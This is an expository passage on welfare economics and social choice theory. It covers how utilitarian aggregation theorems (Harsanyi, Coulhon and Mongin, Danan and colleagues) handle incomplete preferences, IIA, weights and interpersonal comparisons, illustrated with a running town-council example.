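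Another argument for the statewise principle appeals to deference. It holds that Ben may lack a preference for the sweetened plan now because he would lack one if he knew how the coin had landed. Francis and Gustafsson reply with a choice between two bets on a fair coin. One pays an improved prize on heads and the ordinary prize on tails, and the other does the reverse. You know that you will not be indifferent between them once you see the coin, but you should be indifferent now. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, who also rejects the statewise principle, makes the same point. We do not always defer to our better-informed selves, so someone who relies on deference has to explain why it is appropriate for a lack of preference but not for a lack of indifference.

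One reply to Schoenfield's argument starts from the question of how decisions should serve our preferences about outcomes. One answer is to count only the states in which we prefer one option's outcome to the other's. This leads to a cycle of preferences among options. Suppose A+ is better than A, and B is incomparable with both.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | A+ | B | A |
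| Second gamble | A | A+ | B |
| Third gamble | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble beats the second in state 1 and is incomparable with it in the others. In the same way, the second beats the third in state 2, and the third beats the first in state 3. If the states are equally likely, all three gambles offer identical chances.

Francis and Gustafsson prefer to look at the particular considerations behind each outcome. Someone torn between law, which pays better, and poetry, which is more fulfilling, might face Hare's choice with an extra dollar of salary as the sweetener. Each gamble offers on heads the fulfilment that the other offers on tails, so fulfilment favours neither, while money favours the sweetened gamble by a dollar. They also argue directly for stochastic dominance in these cases, from transitivity, the sure-thing principle (a relative of independence) and the claim that only chances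 matter when everything is comparable.

The case for stochastic dominance here seems strong, but it doesn't refute negative dominance. The sweetened plan might deliver the improved theatre, which is better than the theatre the plain plan might deliver, so negative dominance permits Ben to prefer the sweetened plan. The statewise principle compares outcomes only within the same state, whereas negative dominance applies only if no outcome of one lottery is at least as good as any outcome of the other. Tarsney and colleagues therefore think their argument is harder to escape than Hare's.

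### What to give up

Only giving up incompleteness or negative dominance resolves both Ben's coin flip and the case of Patricia and Peter. Giving up ex ante Pareto resolves the two-person case but not Ben's, which involves nobody else. Giving up independence can resolve Ben's case, but independence is not a premise of the two-person argument.

If we reject incompleteness, Harsanyi's original theorem applies again. The results about utility sets remain true, but the sets can then represent only a planner's ignorance or the vagueness of our language. Tarsney and colleagues argue that completeness for outcomes would also imply completeness for lotteries. Take two lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities, and divide each into equally likely states. Replace every outcome with an equally good one involving a fresh set of people, so that nobody exists in more than one state.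 Then move all of these people into a single state. This move changes nobody's prospects, so by Personal Good each lottery is as good as before. Comparing the lotteries now amounts to comparing two large populations, which we can do if all populations are comparable.

The objection to this way out is that we seem to need to settle whether an artist's life is better than a banker's before we adopt any principle about lotteries, not after. Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge this. They also mention a further difficulty with infinite populations, which is that on fairly weak assumptions no complete ranking could be finitely described.

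Some objections to ex ante Pareto (Personal Good) don't depend on incompleteness. Suppose one lottery gives two people 1 each on heads and 0 each on tails, while another uses the coin to choose which of them gets 1.01 and gives the other 0. Personal Good favours the second, but an egalitarian may prefer the first because it guarantees equality. One might also doubt that a prospect is good for anyone, since we don't benefit from how our lives might have gone. Ralf Bader, who noticed the puzzle independently, would give up Personal Good.

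With infinitely many possible outcomes, Personal Good conflicts with dominance even if everything is comparable. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery in which the population might be 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, without limit. In every state, the newest group has a life worth −1 and everyone else has a life worth 1, so the total is always −1. The probabilities are set so that each person, if she exists, has a two-in-three chance of a good life. A second lottery swaps the good and bad lives, so its total is always 1, but each person has only a one-in-three chance of a good life. By Personal Good, the first lottery is better, even though its total is certain to be lower. Russell (2024) shows that a similar conflict between Pareto and statewise dominance arises for many theories besides utilitarianism, and finds all the consistent responses radical.

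These are serious reasons to restrict ex ante Pareto, but restricting it would badly weaken the case for utilitarian aggregation. Harsanyi's theorem and its successors derive the weighted sum from unanimity over lotteries, and unanimity over riskless outcomes is too weak to replace that premise.

Without independence, the changes that a person accepts no longer form a cone. A set of vNM utility functions therefore need not represent her preference, and the aggregation theorems, which add up such functions, no longer apply. Lederman's theory may suit a single person with incomplete preferences, but nobody has yet derived a weighted sum from it.

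None of the aggregation theorems in the earlier sections assumes negative dominance, so they still hold if we reject it. But the statewise principle implies negative dominance, so we would have to reject that too, which conflicts with our intuitions and with the views of philosophers such as Schoenfield. Tarsney and colleagues think rejecting negative dominance is the most natural choice for someone committed to incomparability, and they suggest a weaker replacement. It says that a lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. These outcomes can differ from one completion to another. Ben's coin flip meets this condition, since every function in his set puts either the theatre or the pool above the library. So does any lottery that has a higher expected value than another on every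 function in a set, because a higher average requires at least one outcome of the first lottery to exceed some outcome of the second.

The weaker principle is especially plausible if Ben has a definite ranking that the planner doesn't know. She can then be sure that the coin might select a building he likes better than the library, without knowing which one. If Ben has no definite ranking, the case for rejecting negative dominance depends more on Francis and Gustafsson's argument about the considerations behind his preferences.

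## Neutrality and independence of irrelevant alternatives

The Pareto conditions apply to one profile at a time. If Ben learns to swim and his utility set changes, the council could switch from giving Ann and Ben a weight of 1 each to giving them weights of 5 and 0.1, and it would respect unanimity both times. A ministry or company that combines thousands of people's preferences needs a rule that it can apply to whatever preferences people turn out to have. We can then require the rule to treat different profiles consistently. The best-known requirement of this kind is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which says that society's preference between two options depends only on individuals' preferences between those two. IIA removes much of the council's freedom to fill the gaps in Ben's preferences.

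### Neutrality when everyone has one utility function

Sen objected that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem may depend on the utility functions they multiply. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, agrees that this makes the theorem an inadequate foundation for utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians give everyone the same weight, which requires the social ranking to stay the same if Ann and Ben exchange utility functions. This requirement compares two profiles of utility functions, so it can't be stated within Harsanyi's theorem, which considers only one. Harsanyi claimed in 1977 that a version of Bentham's rule followed from his theorem. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, reply that it can't, for the same reason, and prove a version of the theorem for rules that assign a social ranking to each profile.

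Their rule takes any list of vNM utility functions, one per person, and returns a vNM utility function for society. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- Independence: society's utility for an option depends only on the individuals' utilities for that option.
- Pareto indifference: in every profile, if all individuals are indifferent between two options, so is society.

Together these conditions are equivalent to neutrality. Neutrality says that if everyone's utility for x in one profile equals their utility for y in another, then society's utility for x in the first profile must equal its utility for y in the second. Society's utility for an option therefore depends only on each person's utility for it, not on what the option is.

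To derive neutrality, suppose the theatre in one profile and the pool in another are each worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben. Now take a third profile in which every option has these values. By independence, the theatre has the same social utility in the third profile as in the first, and the pool has the same social utility in the third as in the second. Ann and Ben are both indifferent between the two options in the third profile, so Pareto indifference implies that the theatre's social utility in the first profile equals the pool's in the second.

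It follows that one function S converts people's utility levels into society's, for every option and every profile. Suppose the theatre gives Ann and Ben the levels (4, 0) and the pool gives them (0, 2). An even chance of each gives them (2, 1). Society's utility function is linear in probabilities, so S(2, 1) must lie halfway between S(4, 0) and S(0, 2). We can pick a profile with any two lists of levels and mix the options in any proportion, so S must preserve every average. The only functions that do are weighted sums plus a constant:

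S(u₁, …, uₙ) = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The weights are now the same for every profile. They are positive if society prefers one option to another whenever someone does and nobody has the opposite preference. They are equal if exchanging people's utility functions doesn't change society's preferences.

Mongin later described the independence condition in this proof as strong, because it fixes the number that society assigns to an option and not just how society ranks it. Since critics could say that this demands too much information, he proved the theorem again with an ordinary IIA condition, on which society's ranking of two options depends only on the individuals' utilities for those two. With at least three outcomes, this condition is enough to derive a weighted sum with fixed weights. Both conditions let the rule use people's utility numbers, unlike Kenneth Arrow's original IIA, which lets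 it use only their rankings and leads to his impossibility theorem.

### Neutrality when people have utility sets

In their paper on aggregating utility sets, Danan and colleagues study rules that take a utility set for each person and return one for society. The sets are convex and compact (bounded and containing their boundaries), and a rule must be defined for every possible profile of them.

IIA now needs a definition of the information that a set of functions contains about two options. Danan and colleagues use the set of all pairs of values that the functions assign to the two options. For the theatre and the pool, Ben's function v gives the pair (3, 0), his function w gives (0, 3), and their mixtures fill the line segment between these points. IIA requires that if each individual's set of pairs for two options is the same in two profiles, then society's set is also the same in both.

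Each option now has a utility interval instead of a single utility level. Ben's interval for the theatre runs from 0 to 3. A rule is interval-neutral if society's utility interval for an option depends only on the individuals' utility intervals for it, whatever the option and the profile. IIA and Pareto indifference together imply interval-neutrality. The proof is the same as before, except that in the imaginary profile each person's set consists of constant functions, one for every value in the interval. In that profile, Ben is indifferent between all options, at an unknown level between 0 and 3.

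With single utility functions, neutrality also implies the two conditions we started from, but interval-neutrality does not. Danan and colleagues describe a rule that normally adds up people's utility sets. But if every function in every set is constant, the rule instead returns all functions whose value for each option lies within the sum of the individuals' intervals. The social interval is always the sum of the individual intervals, so the rule is interval-neutral. Now suppose two people are both indifferent between everything, each at an unknown level between 0 and 1. The rule gives society every function with values between 0 and 2, so society cannot compare any two different lotteries, which violates Pareto indifference.

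The rule also violates IIA. Suppose one of the two people finds out that the third of three outcomes is worth exactly 0 to her, while the first two are still worth the same unknown amount. Her evaluation of the first two has not changed, but the exception no longer applies, so the rule adds up sets again and society becomes indifferent between them.

### Why intervals are not linear

The proof for single functions relied on linearity, but intervals are not linear, as Ben's coin flip between the theatre and the pool showed. Linearity also fails when the chances are uneven. A 60 per cent chance of the theatre and a 40 per cent chance of the pool is worth 1.8 on v and 1.2 on w, so its interval runs from 1.2 to 1.8, but the weighted average of the two buildings' intervals runs from 0 to 3. Averaging the intervals combines the theatre's highest value with the pool's highest value, even though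 no single function gives both.

Two weaker claims still hold. U(x) denotes the utility interval of x, and λx + (1 − λ)y denotes a lottery that gives x with probability λ and y otherwise.

1. U(λx + (1 − λ)y) is contained in λU(x) + (1 − λ)U(y).
2. U(λx + (1 − λ)y) contains λ max U(x) + (1 − λ) min U(y).

The first means that mixing options never produces values outside the average of their intervals. For the second, a function that gives x its highest value gives y at least its lowest, so it values the lottery at or above the number in question. A function that gives y its lowest value values the lottery at or below that number. Since the set is convex, some mixture of the two functions gives the lottery exactly that value. In Ben's case, 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8 and 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.2, which are the two ends of the lottery's actual interval.

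These facts are enough to describe every interval-neutral rule. By the first fact, the top of society's interval is a convex function of the tops and bottoms of the individuals' intervals. Danan and colleagues show that it never falls when the top of someone's interval rises or the bottom falls. With some further technical properties, this makes it the maximum of a family of linear functions, with non-negative weights on the tops and non-positive weights on the bottoms. The same family determines the bottom of society's interval.

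If there are at least two outcomes, a rule F is therefore interval-neutral if and only if, for every profile and every option x,

F(U₁, …, Uₙ)(x) = ⋃ (Σ αᵢUᵢ(x) − Σ βᵢUᵢ(x) + γ),

where the union runs over all (α, β, γ) in some convex and compact set Φ, and every αᵢ and βᵢ is zero or positive. Each person's interval enters twice, once with a weight that adds and once with a weight that subtracts.

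The two weights do not generally cancel when utilities are indeterminate. Danan and colleagues compare two rules for a society of two people. One adds up their utility sets, and the other doubles the sum and then subtracts the sum again. If an option is worth exactly 0.5 to each person, both rules give 1. If its interval is 0 to 1 for each person, the first rule gives an interval of 0 to 2, and the second gives −2 to 4.

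| Rule | Calculation | Social interval |
|---|---|---|
| U₁ + U₂ | [0, 1] + [0, 1] | 0 to 2 |
| 2(U₁ + U₂) − (U₁ + U₂) | [0, 4] − [0, 2] | −2 to 4 |

The two copies of each interval can take different values. Society's value reaches 4 when both people's values are 1 in the copies that are added and 0 in the copies that are subtracted. The rule gives each person a net weight of 1, as the plain sum does, but the resulting interval for society is three times as wide.

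### From intervals to utility sets

Society's intervals do not determine its preferences, any more than an individual's do. Danan and colleagues use an example with two outcomes and four functions to show what information the intervals omit.

| | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | u₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One person's set contains the first three functions and their mixtures, and another person's set also contains u₄. Since u₄ is never below u₂ or above u₃, adding it doesn't widen the interval of any lottery. Both sets contain a function that assigns 4 to A and a function that assigns 1 to B, but only the second set contains a function that does both.

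Suppose we add a third outcome, worth 6.5 on all four functions, and consider a lottery with an even chance of B or the new outcome. The lottery is worth 4.75, 3.75 and 4.25 to the person with three functions, while A is worth 1, 2 and 4, so that person prefers the lottery. On u₄, however, the lottery is worth 3.75 and A is worth 4, so the other person can't compare them. The two people have the same interval for every lottery but different preferences.

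If a rule satisfies IIA and Pareto indifference, its social intervals across all profiles determine which of these two sets society has for A and B. Suppose instead that two rules satisfy both conditions and always produce the same social intervals, but in some profile one gives society the smaller set and the other gives it the larger. Take another profile in which everyone's pairs for A and B are unchanged, and everyone is indifferent between A and an even chance of B or a third outcome C. Each person's functions then value C at twice the value of A, minus the value of B. By IIA, society's pairs for A and B stay the same, and by Pareto indifference, society's functions value C by the same formula. The highest value for C is then 6 with the smaller set and 7 with the larger, so the two rules produce different intervals for C, which contradicts the assumption that their intervals are always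 the same.

With at least three outcomes, a rule thus satisfies IIA and Pareto indifference if and only if it has the form

F(U₁, …, Uₙ) = ⋃ (Σ αᵢUᵢ − Σ βᵢUᵢ + γ).

This looks like the formula for intervals, but it now applies to whole utility sets. Such a rule is a union of bi-utilitarian rules.

Pareto preference removes the subtracted terms. Take a society with only Ben in it, and the rule that doubles his set and then subtracts it. Society's set then includes 2v − w, which values the theatre at 6, the library at 1 and the dump at −5. Ben prefers the library to a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the theatre and a 30 per cent chance of the dump. But 2v − w gives the gamble 2.7 and the library only 1, so society does not share his preference. Danan and colleagues prove that IIA and Pareto preference hold if and only if

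F(U₁, …, Uₙ) = ⋃ (Σ θᵢUᵢ + γ),

where the union runs over a convex and compact set Ω of weights and constants, and no weight is negative. They call these rules multi-utilitarian. Ω is unique, unlike the weights that Harsanyi's theorem gives for a single profile.

A multi-utilitarian society can be undecided even if all its members have made up their minds, since it may have several weight vectors, like the council that had not settled on a weight for Ann. Danan and colleagues exclude this with an axiom called determinacy preservation, which says that if every individual has a single utility function, so does society. Adding it to IIA and Pareto preference leaves one weight per person:

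F(U₁, …, Uₙ) = θ₁U₁ + … + θₙUₙ + γ.

The social set contains every function we can get by choosing one function from each person's set and adding them with these weights. For Ann and Ben, with weights of 1, these are the functions between Ann + v and Ann + w. This is as determinate as society can be under IIA and Pareto preference. If people's sets grow, society's set never shrinks.

### Why society cannot resolve indeterminacy

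For any one choice of weights, the width of society's interval for an option is the sum of the individual widths, each multiplied by αᵢ + βᵢ. Ben's interval for the theatre is 3 wide, so if he has a weight of 1, society's interval is at least 3 wide. Society can therefore have a single utility function only if everyone whose utility is indeterminate has zero weight. Danan and colleagues note that these weights do not depend on the profile. If society's utility is determinate in even one profile where Ben's isn't, he has zero weight in every profile, including those where his utility is determinate.

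An example (not theirs) shows where an attempt to choose for Ben goes wrong. Suppose the council always wants a single utility function and Ann's utility is 0 for every option, so only Ben's matters.

1. Ben has v and w. The theatre and the pool both have the interval 0 to 3, so by interval-neutrality the council values them equally. It must then put the same value on an even chance of either. This chance is worth exactly 1.5 to Ben, so the council treats an interval from 0 to 3 like a certain 1.5.
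2. Suppose instead that Ben's two functions give the theatre and the pool 3 and 1.5, and 1.5 and 3. By the same argument, the council treats an interval from 1.5 to 3 like a certain 2.25.
3. Now return to v and w, and add a third function that gives 3 to both buildings. Their intervals are still 0 to 3, so the council still treats each of them, and therefore an even chance of either, like a certain 1.5. But the even chance is now worth anything from 1.5 to 3 to Ben, so the council must also treat it like a certain 2.25.

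The council must value 1.5 and 2.25 equally. By Coulhon and Mongin's theorem, when Ben's level is certain, the council's value is his weight times that level, plus a constant. His weight must therefore be zero.

The contradiction appears only in the third step. If everybody's utility set consisted of the mixtures of at most two functions, as Ben's does, the council could use the midpoint of every interval. The midpoints would always form a single function from the person's own set, so the rule would satisfy both IIA and Pareto preference. But a planner could hardly guarantee this restriction, because some people may hesitate between three views. Danan and colleagues extend their theorems to smaller collections of profiles, provided these are rich enough, which requires sets with more than two corners.

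The theorem is about society's utility, and in special cases society's preferences can be complete even though its utility is indeterminate. Suppose the town may hold a large festival, a small one or none, worth 10, 5 and 0 to Ann. Ben doesn't know whether he would enjoy it, so his values are 1, 0.5 and 0 on one function and −1, −0.5 and 0 on another. With weights of 1, the totals run from 11, 5.5 and 0 to 9, 4.5 and 0. Society's utility functions are all positive multiples of one another, so society ranks every lottery as Ann does. The council doesn't have to resolve Ben's indecision, because Ann's preference outweighs it. This can't happen in the original town if Ben has any weight, because v and w would still rank some lotteries differently after any multiple of Ann's function was added to both.

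### The difference between one profile and many

Under the single-profile theorem, the council could use only v for Ben and rank everything. The additional restriction in the multi-profile setting comes from IIA. The Pareto conditions and the assumption that society's preference comes from vNM functions are the same in both settings. Requiring a rule for every profile is not enough to add the restriction, because a rule that picks one function from each person's set and adds them up always satisfies Pareto preference.

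Suppose the council averages the functions at the corners of each person's set. For Ben, the average of v and w values the theatre and the pool at 1.5 each. After adding Ann's utilities, the council prefers the theatre by 2.5 to 1.5. Then suppose Ben becomes less certain about the library, and his set gains a function that agrees with w except that it values the library at 2. His set still contains the same pairs of values for the theatre and the pool. But the average of the three corners values the theatre at 1 and the pool at 2, so both totals are 2 and the council is indifferent. This violates IIA, because Ben's view of the theatre and the pool hasn't changed.

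IIA also prevents society from making weights depend on which utility functions it uses. For a single profile, the council could give Ben a weight of ¼ when it uses v and ¾ when it uses w, with Ann getting the rest. Under IIA and Pareto preference, it must apply each weight vector to every combination of functions, so its set must also contain the sums with ¾ on v and ¼ on w. Danan and colleagues see some appeal in separating weights from utilities, but IIA does so only by making society use every utility function in everyone's set. They leave open whether a weaker condition could keep the separation and still let society select among people's utility functions.

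### Whether IIA deserves this much force

The averaging council illustrates the strongest argument for IIA. It would be strange if the choice between a theatre and a pool depended on how many views Ben might hold about libraries. The condition also saves work, since a planner comparing two buildings needs to know only what people think of those two.

IIA allows the planner to use relevant evidence. If she learns that Ben prefers the theatre to the library, she can rule out some mixtures of v and w, and his pairs for the theatre and the pool then run only from (3, 0) to (1, 2). Because these pairs have changed, IIA allows society's view of the two buildings to change too.

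Peitler and Schlag argue that IIA excludes some relevant information, using an example from the economist David Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. A planner who knows only who prefers which option would be inclined to choose x. She can learn how little the extra toy matters by asking about other possible options, such as one in which a different child dies, but IIA requires her to disregard the answers.

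This objection applies to IIA for preferences. Under the version that Danan and colleagues use, the planner knows everyone's utilities for x and y. If these utilities are comparable between people, the planner can already see that four children gain almost nothing and the fifth loses nearly everything. But if they come only from each child's own preferences, the planner has to choose a unit for each child, and any method of choosing it that depends on other options will violate IIA.

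Peitler and Schlag rescale each person's utilities so that the worst possible option is 0 and the best is 1, then add them up. Suppose Ben's only utility function is v. He gains 2 from having the theatre instead of the library, out of a range of 8 between the theatre and the dump, or 0.25 after rescaling. Ann loses 1 out of a range of 7, or about 0.14, so the theatre wins. If the dump were worth −12 to Ben instead of −5, and his utilities for the theatre and the library stayed the same, his gain would be 2 out of 15, or about 0.13, and the library would win. Peitler and Schlag accept this kind of dependence on a third option and replace IIA with a weaker condition, which lets the planner ignore preferences about an infeasible option only if, for each person, some lottery over the remaining options is exactly as good as that option.

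Their argument gives the planner a reason to look at other options when choosing units, but not to choose v over w. Both functions have a range of 8, so rescaling them leaves Ben as undecided as before. We can therefore accept the kindergarten example and still object to the averaging council.

Whether society should inherit Ben's indecision depends on the reason for it. If Ben really has no ranking, the conclusion seems right, but IIA is a roundabout way to reach it. Kurata and Nakamura's Pareto* condition protects withheld judgements directly and within a single profile. It is also less strict in some cases. Without the theatre, it let the council rank everything and still give Ben some weight, which is impossible under IIA and Pareto preference.

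If Ben has a definite ranking that the planner doesn't know, the case for leaving society undecided is much weaker. A rule that takes only sets as input cannot use any probabilities she assigns to v and w. But if she has those probabilities and a common scale, she can average v and w before applying the rule, so that Ben's entry in the profile is a single function. Coulhon and Mongin's theorem then applies, and society can be determinate without violating IIA. In this case, the theorem for utility sets shows what is lost by leaving out the probabilities, and is no reason for her to remain undecided if she has them.

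A planner without probabilities cannot guarantee a complete ranking by weakening IIA as Mongin did, so that it restricts only society's ranking and not its utility numbers. Danan's impossibility theorem in *Partial Utilitarianism* assumes only a condition of that kind. Danan and colleagues suggest relaxing the vNM axioms for society instead, for example by ranking options by their lowest possible total. With weights of 1, the lowest totals are 3 for the library, 1 for the theatre and 0 for the pool, so the council can rank all three. But an even chance of theatre or pool has a total of 2 on every function, so the council would rather toss a coin between the two buildings than have either for certain.

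## Weights, units and the sense in which the result is still a sum

Most of the councils so far have given Ann and Ben a weight of 1 each. If both had complete preferences, the weights would set an exchange rate between their units of utility, and we could change either person's unit as long as we changed the weight to match. But Ben's set contains many functions, each with its own unit, and no single weight can match them all.

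### One weight and many units

Doubling w and leaving v alone doesn't change Ben's preference, but it does change the council's totals.

| | Ann + v | Ann + w | Ann + 2w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Library | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Dump | −10 | −10 | −15 |

With v and w, the council prefers the library to the pool. With v and 2w, it can't compare them, because the library leads by 3 in the first column and the pool leads by 2 in the last. So a fixed weight of 1 gives two different social preferences for the same individual preferences.

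To get the original council back, we have to vary Ben's weight, setting it to 1 on v, ½ on 2w, and ⅔ on an even mixture of the two. Whether Ben "always has the same weight" therefore depends on which of two equally accurate descriptions of his preference we use.

Fixing the units doesn't make the weights unique either. Danan and colleagues point out that we can sometimes get the same social function by using a different function for one person and adjusting the weights. For example, suppose the theatre is off the list and a council values the pool at 0, the library at 3 and the dump at −10. Weights of 1 each reproduce these numbers if we use v for Ben, and so do weights of about 1.69 for Ann and 0.19 for Ben if we use w and add a constant. We therefore can't tell from the council's ranking whether Ben counts as much as Ann or about a ninth as much. Danan calls the weights in Harsanyi's theorem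 almost arbitrary unless we fix the utility functions, and thinks incomplete preferences make the problem worse.

### Weights that change with the function

In 2015 Danan and colleagues gave an example where society cannot choose its weights and its utility functions separately. It uses the same four outcomes as their earlier example. Person 1 has the single utility function u₁, and person 2 has f, g and their mixtures. Society's set of utility functions consists of ¾u₁ + ¼f, ¼u₁ + ¾g and the mixtures of these two sums.

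| | u₁ | f | g | ¾u₁ + ¼f | ¼u₁ + ¾g | ¾u₁ + ¼g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This society satisfies Pareto preference. It uses the weights ¾ and ¼ and the function g, but not together, so its set excludes the last column, ¾u₁ + ¼g. Including that function would change society's preferences. Society prefers a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of C to one with a 60 per cent chance of B and a 40 per cent chance of D, by 0.55 to 0.45 on one of its functions and by 0.25 to 0.15 on the other. But ¾u₁ + ¼g ranks the second lottery higher, by 0.45 to 0.35, so a society that combined weights and functions freely could not compare the two.

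Danan and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a useful general test, stated in terms of preferences, for when the separation is possible. The multi-utilitarian rules of the previous section achieve the separation, but only by using every utility function in each person's set.

However, the example depends on the units of f and g. Multiplying society's two functions by 4/3 and 4 turns them into u₁ + f/3 and u₁ + 3g without changing its preferences. The functions f/3 and 3g and their mixtures represent person 2's preference just as well as the original set. With this new set, both people always have a weight of 1, so the weights no longer depend on which utility function is used. Danan and colleagues hold the utility sets fixed, which makes sense if the planner has measured f and g on a common scale of well-being. But then society counts person 2 a third as much as person 1 if f is right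 and three times as much if g is right, which would be hard to justify. If the functions come only from preferences, the varying weights may just compensate for an arbitrary choice of units.

### Gaps within a person and gaps between people

Ben is undecided about which building he would rather have. A planner may also be unable to weigh a gain for Ben against a loss for Ann, even if both of them can rank every option. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) observed that the literature had concentrated on two extremes, where people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all. He developed a theory of the cases in between.

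In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) describes Sen's model as a weighted sum whose weight vector is an unknown member of a convex cone. One option is better than another if its total is higher for every weight vector in the cone. Sen's example was whether Nero gained more welfare from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost.

Suppose Nero and 1,000 other Romans all have complete preferences. Nero's weight is 1, and the planner knows only that each other Roman's weight is between 0.1 and 10.

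| | Nero | Other Romans | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Rome | +30 | −5 for each of 1,000 | −49,970 to −470 |
| Seizing one house for a palace | +30 | −20 for one | −170 to +28 |

The Pareto conditions don't settle either case, because Nero gains and somebody else loses. The planner can still conclude that burning Rome is worse, even though some of her weights differ by a factor of 100. She can't rank seizing the house until she learns more about the weights. If she could rule out weights below 1.5 for the owner, seizing it would never be an improvement.

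Pivato argues that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions. The comparisons fail when people's circumstances are similar, but a mistake is likely to do less harm in those cases.

A planner may be undecided about more than the weights. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) study disagreement about how much to favour the worse off. Their axioms lead to a set of evaluation functions, each of which transforms people's levels of well-being and adds up the results. If the set contains the plain sum and the sum of square roots, the planner can't rank levels of 4 and 4 against levels of 1 and 8, because the second pair has the higher sum but the lower sum of square roots.

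### Where exchange rates come from

In Baucells and Shapley's theory, exchange rates come from the joint preferences of pairs of people. They show that if every individual and every pair has complete preferences, and some technical conditions hold, then groups of every size also have complete preferences, represented by weighted sums. Because the exchange rates must leave no room for arbitrage, the preferences of n − 1 pairs determine all the weights, provided that those pairs link everyone together. In a town of 1,000 people, a planner would need to ask about only 999 suitably chosen pairs out of 499,500.

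The choice of which pairs to compare matters more when exchange rates are only approximate. Suppose each rate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the planner links Ann to Bob, Bob to Carla and Carla to Dan, the rate between Ann and Dan could be wrong by a factor of eight. If the planner instead compares everyone directly with Ann, no rate between two people can be wrong by more than a factor of four.

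Pivato describes a person by a physical state, such as her health and wealth, and a psychological state, which includes her beliefs and desires. Instead of starting from utility functions, he assumes an incomplete ordering of the combinations of these states. The ordering can have gaps within one psychology, as when someone who has never tasted yak's milk or camel's milk has no opinion about which she would prefer. It can also have gaps between two psychologies. He argues that we already make some comparisons between psychologies, because education and psychotherapy change people's psychology, and anyone who chooses them is choosing between possible future selves.

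*Risky social choice with incomplete or noisy interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2013) starts with an incomplete ordering of this kind in a version with lotteries. The earlier working paper also covers a complete ordering that the planner doesn't know. This is the same distinction as between Ben having no ranking and Ben having a hidden one.

Comparisons between people can give the weights a meaning, but if Ben has a utility set, they may give him a different weight for each function. Suppose the planner judges that Ann with the library would be as well off as Ben with the theatre, and that the two would be equally badly off with the dump. Moving from the dump to the library is worth 7 to Ann, while moving from the dump to the theatre is worth 8 to Ben on v but only 5 on w. If these gains are equal, Ben's weight must be 7/8 on v and 7/5 on w. So a single consistent standard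 can produce weights that change with the function. If the planner had instead judged Ann and Ben equally well off with the library, which is worth 6 more to Ben than the dump on both functions, Ben's weight would have been 7/6 on both.

A planner may instead be able to compare people precisely when the people themselves are undecided. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, considers people who have a definite utility function for each group of goods but no settled way to weigh one group against another. The planner can compare different people's gains within each group.

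For instance, a town has ten hours of nursing and ten hours of music lessons to divide between Ann and Ben. Each gets a benefit of √h from h hours of nursing. Ben also gets √h from h hours of lessons, but Ann gets 2√h. The sum of benefits from nursing is highest when each gets five hours, and the sum from lessons is highest when Ann gets eight hours and Ben gets two. The planner does not need to know how either of them weighs nursing against lessons. Mandler proves that there is a unique utilitarian optimum whenever the benefit from each group of goods depends only on the goods in that group, and extra amounts bring diminishing benefits.

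This works because the amounts of nursing and lessons are fixed. A council could not use it to decide whether to build a theatre or a pool. The planner's allocation may also conflict with what people want if both would rather trade some nursing for some lessons. Mandler shows that such conflicts disappear when people's preferences are incomplete enough, since they then have few definite preferences for the planner to violate.

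### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Peitler and Schlag use relative utilitarianism, which adds up utilities scaled from 0 to 1 and needs no outside evidence about units. They start from five conditions. The first three are that society's ranking satisfies the vNM axioms, satisfies a strong Pareto condition, and stays the same if people exchange preferences. The third is stronger than requiring the ranking to stay the same if people exchange utility functions, because it applies without any prior choice of units. The other two are IIA and menu independence, which says that removing an option from the menu doesn't change how society ranks the rest. The five conditions are jointly inconsistent, so Peitler and Schlag derive the rule by weakening one of the last two.

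The scale is determined by the best and worst options on the current menu if menu independence is weakened, and by the best and worst of all possible options if IIA is weakened instead. Both theorems need at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people.

In the menu version, when there are only two options, everybody who isn't indifferent gives 1 to one and 0 to the other, so adding up the utilities is the same as counting votes. In the kindergarten example, four children would outvote the fifth and get their extra toy, and the fifth would die. The other version can avoid this, but somebody has to decide which options are possible. It also gives everyone the same range by definition, whether the worst possible option is a disaster for them or a mild disappointment.

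Further choices arise when a person has a utility set. One could scale Ben's whole set by its lowest and highest values. For v and w these are −5 and 3, so both functions get a range of 1. Replacing w with 2w doesn't change Ben's preference, but the lowest and highest values become −10 and 6, and v's range shrinks to ½. Scaling each function separately avoids this, but a mixture can still have a smaller range than the functions it combines. The even mixture of v and w gives 1.5 to the theatre and the pool and −5 to the dump. Its range is 6.5, compared with 8 for v and for w, because it averages out their disagreement. We can either scale v and w and then mix them, or mix them first and then scale every mixture.

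The two procedures can lead to different social preferences, for example when the choice is between a coin flip for the theatre or the pool and a lottery that gives the library but has an 8 per cent risk of the dump.

| Function used for Ben | Total for the coin flip | Total for the library lottery |
|---|---|---|
| v or w, scaled | 1.598 | 1.610 |
| Even mixture of scaled v and scaled w | 1.598 | 1.610 |
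| Even mixture of v and w, then scaled | 1.786 | 1.769 |

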